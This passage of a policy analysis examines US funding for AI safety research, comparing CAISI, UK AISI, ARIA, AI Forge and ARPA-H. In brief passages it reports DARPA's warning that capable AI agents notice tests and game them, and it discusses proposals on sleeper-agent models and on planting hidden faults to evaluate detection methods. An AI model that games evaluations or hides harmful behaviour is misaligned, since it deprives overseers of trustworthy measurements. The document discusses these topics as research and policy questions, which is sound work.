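More money would also do little if officials ignore what CAISI finds. Transformer reports that the center played only a minor part in the administration's decisions to restrict exports of two Anthropic models and to delay an OpenAI release. CAISI had apparently tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, but senior White House and cabinet officials fought over the decision among themselves. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four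 days in the job.

In June, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. If that continues, NIST cannot deliver the published reports it promised Congress in return for the additional $16 million. Unpublished tests can still help the government and the companies involved, but outside researchers cannot check or build on them.

### The British institute

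The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work and has far more money. It has described its funding as £66 million a year, or about $88 million. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The funding ratio is consistent with a CAISI budget of $15 million, which includes the loan, rather than the $10 million appropriation alone.

The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is some evidence that UK AISI gets more done, but CAISI may have reported problems privately, and companies choose what to publish. The comparison also does not show how much of the difference is due to money. UK AISI's findings have a better chance of reaching people who can act on them, because the institute works closely with Britain's cybersecurity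 agency and the institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

Like CAISI, UK AISI cannot compel companies to do anything. Its example suggests that a testing office can be useful without regulatory powers if it has enough skilled staff and the government listens to it. A sixfold increase in CAISI's budget would provide the staff but would not ensure that the government listens.

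### Research grants and shared funding

UK AISI also pays outside researchers. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The backers included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic, so the £15 million is not all public money.

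Such partnerships let a government institute support more research than it could alone, and companies can contribute computing power that universities lack. But Anthropic also makes models that UK AISI tests. A company that helps pay for safety research may prefer projects that improve its products over projects that could show those products are unsafe. An independent selection process would reduce this risk.

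The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency that gives its program directors much the same freedom as ARPA-E, runs a more specialized program called Safeguarded AI. It started in 2024 with £59 million over several years and aims to develop mathematical guarantees for AI systems used in settings such as power grids. In the original design, one system would propose an action, and another would check it against a model of the world and a list of safety requirements. The action would go ahead only with a proof that the risk of breaking those requirements was acceptably low.

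That would be a stronger assurance than testing can give, because testers can never try every situation. But it would still depend on the model of the world. If engineers left out one way a power line can fail, a proof that the grid was safe would not cover that failure. Mathematical guarantees will probably work best for machines with a limited task, and be much harder to achieve for a general assistant that can write software and talk to anyone.

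In the United States, NSF started a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which give away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They planned to spend $20 million and announced the first $10.9 million in awards that October. Both totals include private money, so they overstate what taxpayers provided.

Joint programs like this let a donor increase public research without lobbying Congress. NSF already has reviewers, grant rules and university contacts, and a donor can persuade it with a modest donation to open a program in a neglected field. But if NSF pays its share from its existing computer science budget, that share only displaces other research.

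Federal spending on AI safety research is hard to add up because the total depends on which research is counted. The defense agency DARPA, for example, has used its GARD program to pay for work on protecting AI systems from deliberately misleading inputs. This work can improve safety by making a vision system harder to trick into missing a stop sign, but DARPA's main interest is reliable military equipment. Counting all such work would make the public budget look much larger than counting only research on controlling highly capable AI.

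### The campaigns for more money

In April 2023 Anthropic proposed an extra $15 million for NIST's work on AI in fiscal year 2024. Congress provided $10 million that year for NIST's new AI safety institute. This is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because the Biden administration and members of Congress also wanted such an office. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofit groups urged Congress to give the institute a legal basis by the end of the year. Congress did not. H.R. 9363, if enacted, would do so more than two years later.

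Companies have mixed reasons for supporting a public testing office. They benefit from trusted standards and from government knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons, which they cannot easily get themselves. They may also prefer voluntary tests by a small office to binding regulation. As with the energy executives, their support is weak evidence that the money would be well spent.

In 2024, a group of researchers including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton made a much larger proposal in the journal Science. They wanted big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike a fixed sum, this share would grow automatically with spending on AI. But funders could meet the target by relabeling research, as governments could with the Mission Innovation pledge. Under the 2027 request, CAISI's share of NIST's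 AI budget would rise from about 20 percent to 37 percent. NIST could then claim to spend more than a third on safety, even though some of CAISI's work concerns competition with China.

Philanthropy also funds some of the public discussion of CAISI. Transformer, which published an article arguing that CAISI lacks money, authority and influence, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The article's figure for the 2026 appropriation matches FedScoop's and Roll Call's, but its account of the private talks in Congress is harder to check.

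Several newer campaigns call for rules more than research money. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, legal liability, and government power to halt the release of models that pose catastrophic risks. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, wants new laws on AI, social media and data centers, as well as hearings with company heads. Lau and colleagues report that in November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. They plan to help write AI bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

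These efforts could still lead to larger budgets, because a government that requires incident reports needs people to read and investigate them. But enforcing the rules could use up much of the new money. If Congress gave CAISI $100 million and the job of overseeing private auditors, the center might have little left for research into safer AI.

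## Where the energy case fits AI safety research and where it does not

Several people have proposed a government funder for AI safety research modeled partly on DARPA, and the Trump administration has started a small, similar program. Comparing these efforts with ARPA-E requires a lot of inference, because the people who evaluated ARPA-E were not studying AI and the new program had published no results by late August 2026.

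### Proposals and a first program

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, June 2025) proposed a research consortium under DARPA and NSF, in which AI companies would provide computing power and access to their models. It also proposed a fellowship in which researchers would serve fixed terms making small, fast grants, and those who did well could go on to run larger programs. Kraprayoon put the cost of the fellowship and its grants at about $40 million a year.

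In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono proposes a $250 million pilot focused solely on models that suddenly start to behave in harmful ways. A new office would lead the work with companies. The essay is part of *The Launch Sequence*, a collection from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a center that would partly address the loss of human control over AI.

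In July 2025, a month after Kraprayoon's memo, the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for a research program under DARPA, NSF and CAISI. The result is AI Forge, which will pay university teams to work on problems that matter to the military and the intelligence agencies. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants, it covers three subjects:

- interpretability, or understanding why a system behaves as it does
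- control, or keeping a system within the limits people set
- adversarial robustness, or making a system withstand deliberate attacks

DARPA expects to pay $750,000 to $3 million or more for each project, which can last up to a year. A statement by the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *United States*, lists $40 million for AI Forge. That would pay for 13 to 53 projects in DARPA's range.

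Going by the dates, Kraprayoon could have influenced the Action Plan, but a month is very little time. DARPA credits both conversations with the plan's writers and a workshop with companies and agencies, and does not mention the memo among its main sources. IFP reports that many of its 2025 proposals have gained "real-world traction", which can mean much less than an appropriation.

AI Forge also departs from the ARPA model in how it selects teams. GovSignals explains on the program's website that a Governing Council chooses them after a day of pitches. A council that has to agree may pass over proposals that divide opinion, which ARPA-E's directors tended to favor.

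These ideas have drawn more rival proposals than direct criticism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes that the government compel the heads of the leading AI companies to cooperate on a joint project run by officials from the Department of Energy or NIST. That would solve the problem of access to models, but it would probably require a law far more controversial than the one that created ARPA-E.

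### What happened when Congress copied DARPA for health

In March 2022 Congress created the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) and gave it $1 billion in the same law, so it avoided the year and a half that ARPA-E spent without money. A foundation had proposed a health version of DARPA in 2017, two former Obama White House officials wrote a plan for one in 2020, and Joe Biden's campaign adopted it. The foundation's proposal came early enough to have had an influence, but the support of a president and of the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) probably mattered more.

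The table, in millions of dollars, comes from ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026).

| Fiscal year | President's request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6,500 | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| 2024 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 945 | 1,500 |

Congress gave ARPA-H far less than Biden first wanted, but more than three times what ARPA-E received in its best year. This was also three times the $500 million authorized for ARPA-H for 2026. A low authorization therefore need not limit the funding of an office that appropriators like, which is encouraging for CAISI's supporters. But AI safety research lacks the patients' groups and hospitals that support medical research in every state.

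Steady funding did not make ARPA-H independent. The Trump administration dismissed its first director in February 2025 (Fierce Biotech, *ARPA-H director removed by Trump administration*). A spokesperson said the health department wanted the agency's leadership to match the president's priorities (Fierce Biotech, *ARPA-H data chief departs over disagreement with mRNA vaccine rollback*). An acting director ran the agency until November, when Alicia Jackson, a former DARPA official, took over (BioSpace, *Former DARPA Official Jackson Named ARPA-H Head*).

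*ARPA-H Emerges As Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding And Staffing Fluctuations* (Chun, 2026) reports that ARPA-H ended three programs in 2025, on hospital cybersecurity, AI for medical imaging, and preventive care. In February 2026 it laid off at least 15 people, about a ninth of its staff, in the same week that Congress renewed its $1.5 billion in funding. *ARPA-H Refocuses To Embrace MAHA Priorities* (Robles, 2026) reports that Jackson has since moved the agency toward the administration's "Make America Healthy Again" agenda.

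The ARPA model depends on stopping work that fails. An elected administration is also entitled to set priorities for its agencies, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a program ended because the research went badly or because it no longer suited the president.

This could do more harm in AI safety, where good research may embarrass a large company or contradict the White House. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's task of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. A move might reduce that conflict, but it would not protect CAISI from the president, who appoints the head of every department.

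ARPA-H's early results are hard to judge because the agency reports them itself. One project aims to print a working human heart in under an hour and has so far printed the structure of a full-size heart in four hours. Another has scored 66.7 million combinations of drugs and diseases to find new uses for old drugs. ARPA-H describes one patient who recovered after doctors used the project's tools to choose his treatment. A cybersecurity team's findings are more convincing because other engineers can check them. The team found flaws in a widely used patient monitor, and then found new ones in the manufacturer's repairs.

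### Who would pay for the research otherwise

The energy campaigners could point out that energy companies spent very little on research. AI companies spend heavily on research and pay for much of the safety work themselves, so advocates of public funding have to argue that the companies neglect particular kinds of safety research.

Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. Companies have less reason to fund basic research into why models develop unexpected abilities, or years of work on protecting their systems from foreign governments. They may also neglect the harm that many companies' AI agents could cause by interacting, because it is unclear who would be liable. DARPA likewise believes that the problems in AI Forge lack funding because they promise no quick commercial return. Both arguments resemble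 the economists' case for energy research, because rivals can copy a published safety method and a company does not bear all the harm it causes. But these are arguments about incentives, and nobody has measured spillovers from AI safety research as Myers and Lanahan did for energy grants.

The small number of leading AI companies may also make public money less necessary. For example, a hypothetical test for dangerous behavior might cost $30 million to develop, save each of five companies $10 million, and prevent $40 million of harm to the public. No company would pay for it alone, but all five would gain by contributing $6 million each. If the test cost $60 million, each share would be $12 million and the companies would refuse, even though the total benefit is $90 million. Developing the test would then require public money, or a law that made the companies pay for the harm.

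Companies do not always cooperate when it would benefit them, because they compete for customers and staff. American utilities spent less on their joint research institute after deregulation made them rivals. A public program can at least require grantees to share their work. According to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, participants in AI Forge will have to share what they invent, preferably as open-source software.

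### Money, people and access to models

ARPA-H shows that an agency can have plenty of money and still lack staff. GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2024) found that ARPA-H had only 15 program managers two years after its creation and no proper hiring plan. Agency officials complained that private companies paid more, though Congress had allowed ARPA-H to pay up to $400,000 a year, the president's salary. In 2025 its 58 employees on a special pay scale earned about $262,000 on average, far more than CAISI plans to pay its new scientists and engineers.

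By then ARPA-H had 27 program managers, against a target of 50. It committed only 6.9 percent of its 2025 money within the first year, against a target of 60 percent. The change of leadership probably explains part of this, and ARPA-H did not necessarily lose the uncommitted money, since Congress gave it more than a year to commit its first appropriation. But a larger budget would not have solved either problem. CAISI would face the same difficulty if Congress suddenly raised its budget to $100 million, and it would be competing for staff with employers that pay even more than drug companies do.

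Safety researchers outside the companies also need access to the most capable models and enough computing power to study them. An ARPA-E team could buy most of its equipment with its award, but no grant can force a company to let outsiders examine the inside of an unreleased model. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge for DARPA, says in NSF's announcement that the companies have the models and computing power, while universities have the basic research and the future talent. The program promises to give university teams both models and computing power. If it does, that access may be more useful to them than the money.

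The best argument for starting with money is that it creates the other inputs over time. Grants pay for doctoral students, some of whom become the experts that government needs. Money can also pay for computing time, and some useful research requires only models that anyone can download. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their interest in AI Forge, and it takes this response as proof of urgent national demand. But the responses, like the 3,700 concept papers ARPA-E received in 2009, are evidence of interest more than ability.

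### How anyone could tell whether the research worked

ARPA-E can measure its results by patents and private investment. The same measures would work badly for AI safety, because a company that sells safety tests could attract investors by making tests that are easy to pass. Counting publications would reward research even if no AI company used it.

It is more useful to ask whether a method finds or prevents real faults. But DARPA warns that capable AI agents can notice when they are being tested and "game" the test, and that results on today's tests do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. A battery cannot detect a test and change its behavior. DARPA also warns that automated tools may produce explanations of a model's behavior that sound convincing but are wrong. A funder that paid researchers for persuasive explanations would get more of these wrong ones.

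One answer is to plant known faults and see who finds them. Miyazono proposes a related approach in which one group looks for ways that companies' training methods could produce hidden faults, and another assesses the tools for preventing them. A funder could go further by preparing 100 models, half of them with a hidden fault, and giving them to research teams without telling them which models are faulty.

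A team's method that flags 45 of the 50 faulty models and 5 of the 50 sound ones works well on faults of that kind, but it may still be unreliable in practice. If only one real model in a hundred has such a fault, the method will flag about ten sound models for each faulty one it finds. Real faults may also differ from planted ones, and teams may learn what kind of fault the funder likes to plant. The funder would have to keep changing the faults and have someone other than the grant winners run the test.

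Even a good test cannot show that the research prevented a disaster. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 2 percent, the chance of ten years without one is 82 percent. If research halves the yearly chance, the ten-year figure rises to 90 percent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the research had worked. Energy research is also slow to produce results, but it eventually leads to power plants whose output and cost anyone can measure.

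### Speed

ARPA-E made its first awards four years after the academies' committee recommended it. In 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic each estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. Four years at that rate is twelve doublings, which would take AI systems from one-hour tasks to tasks that require about two years of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but even with a much slower one, a new agency that took four years to start would be studying very different systems from those its founders had in mind.

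Creating a new agency is still slow. ARPA-H announced its first program managers about three years after the 2020 plan for it. AI Forge has moved faster because it uses existing agencies and needed no new law, but GovSignals listed no open challenges or active projects in late August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan. At the estimated rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown more than ninefold in those 13 months.

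To account for this, NSF and DARPA plan to revise AI Forge's list of research problems every six months and limit projects to one year. ARPA-E's projects usually ran for two or three years, which would be too long for research on the weaknesses of one particular model. Other results, such as a way to check whether a test predicts real behavior, could remain useful for many generations of models but may take several years to develop. A program made up entirely of one-year projects would probably neglect such work.

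Starting a program quickly also conflicts with making it last. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could begin at once by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money to safety and security, but says that a program with its own law and appropriation would better survive changes of staff. The next administration can also easily reverse a transfer that an agency made without a vote in Congress.

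### What AI companies would gain

The executives who campaigned for energy research ran companies that could sell more equipment if the research succeeded. AI companies have a larger stake in the results of safety research, because it is about their own products and may show that some of them are dangerous.

In Kraprayoon's consortium, companies would provide models and computing power in return for early access to the results, full commercial rights, and publicly funded researchers working on "their deployment challenges". This may be a fair exchange, but it also gives companies a reason to prefer research that helps them sell AI. A bank may refuse to use a model that can be tricked into revealing customers' data, so a solution is worth a lot to the company that made the model. Research showing that nobody can yet control a more powerful model would be worth much less to that company, and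 might hurt its business.

Eight leading AI companies took part in the workshop that shaped AI Forge's research problems. Industry also belongs to the forum that NSF says will "fund, guide and manage" the projects. The companies know better than anyone where their systems fail, so a program without them might study the wrong problems. But the list they helped shape may leave out subjects that all of them would rather avoid, and outsiders could not tell from the list what was missing.

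A company's support is better evidence when the company has something to lose by giving it. An AI company gives up very little by asking for a larger research budget, but it takes a real risk if it lets independent researchers test its best model and publish whatever they find. General Electric and Cummins never had to make a comparable offer, because energy researchers could do most of their work without the companies' permission.

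### Research that also improves the product

Just as energy research can make oil and gas cheaper, AI safety research can make AI more powerful or easier to sell. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The sponsors of AI Forge welcome this effect. An NSF official said the program would "propel advancements in AI capabilities", and the program's stated hypothesis is that such research will speed up the use of AI by companies and government.

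More use can cancel out a gain in safety. If a new method halves the chance of a serious error on each task, but people then trust the system enough to give it three times as many tasks, the number of serious errors rises by half. The extra tasks may still be worth doing if the errors are like those of a careless clerk, but probably not if a single error could kill many people.

The best reply is that AI companies already spend enormous sums on making their systems more capable, so a $40 million public program can add very little to that work but could add a good deal to neglected safety research. This is convincing for small grants to many universities, but less so for a single discovery that every company adopts, because a method that made all their systems safer might also increase their use.

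Some subjects carry less of this risk than others. Tests for dangerous abilities mostly provide information, though a developer can also use them to learn what to improve. AI Forge includes work on secure "sandboxes" that restrict what an AI agent can do, but DARPA wants these to work without making the agent less effective in military use. People who think military AI is one of the main dangers will see that as a drawback.

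### Research in place of rules

Critics of the energy campaign feared that Congress would fund research and use it as an excuse not to regulate emissions. AI policy already has an example of this kind of bargain in the draft Great American AI Act, which combined more money for CAISI with limits on state AI laws. A research budget is cheap and has few opponents, so a legislator who wants to avoid regulating AI companies has good reason to offer one.

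The opposing argument is that regulators need something to measure, because a law cannot sensibly require a model to pass a safety test that nobody has invented. ARPA-H, for example, is investing $62 million in an AI agent that would help care for people with heart disease, and the project could create a route for regulators to approve similar medical AI (Hughes, 2026, *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*). If it does, the research will have made regulation easier.

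However, medicine already had a regulator that could keep unsafe products off the market. CAISI has no such power, so a company could still release a model that failed even a much better test.

Without regulation, research is also likely to achieve less in AI safety than it did in energy. Once solar panels became cheap enough, people bought them to save money, whether or not they cared about the climate. Some safety methods will spread this way because customers want reliable products. Others will make a model slower, more expensive or less capable, and a company that adopts them will lose business to rivals that don't. Companies will use those methods widely only if regulators, courts or large customers require them. Research can establish whether such a method works and how much it affects speed, cost and capability, which legislators would need to know before requiring it.
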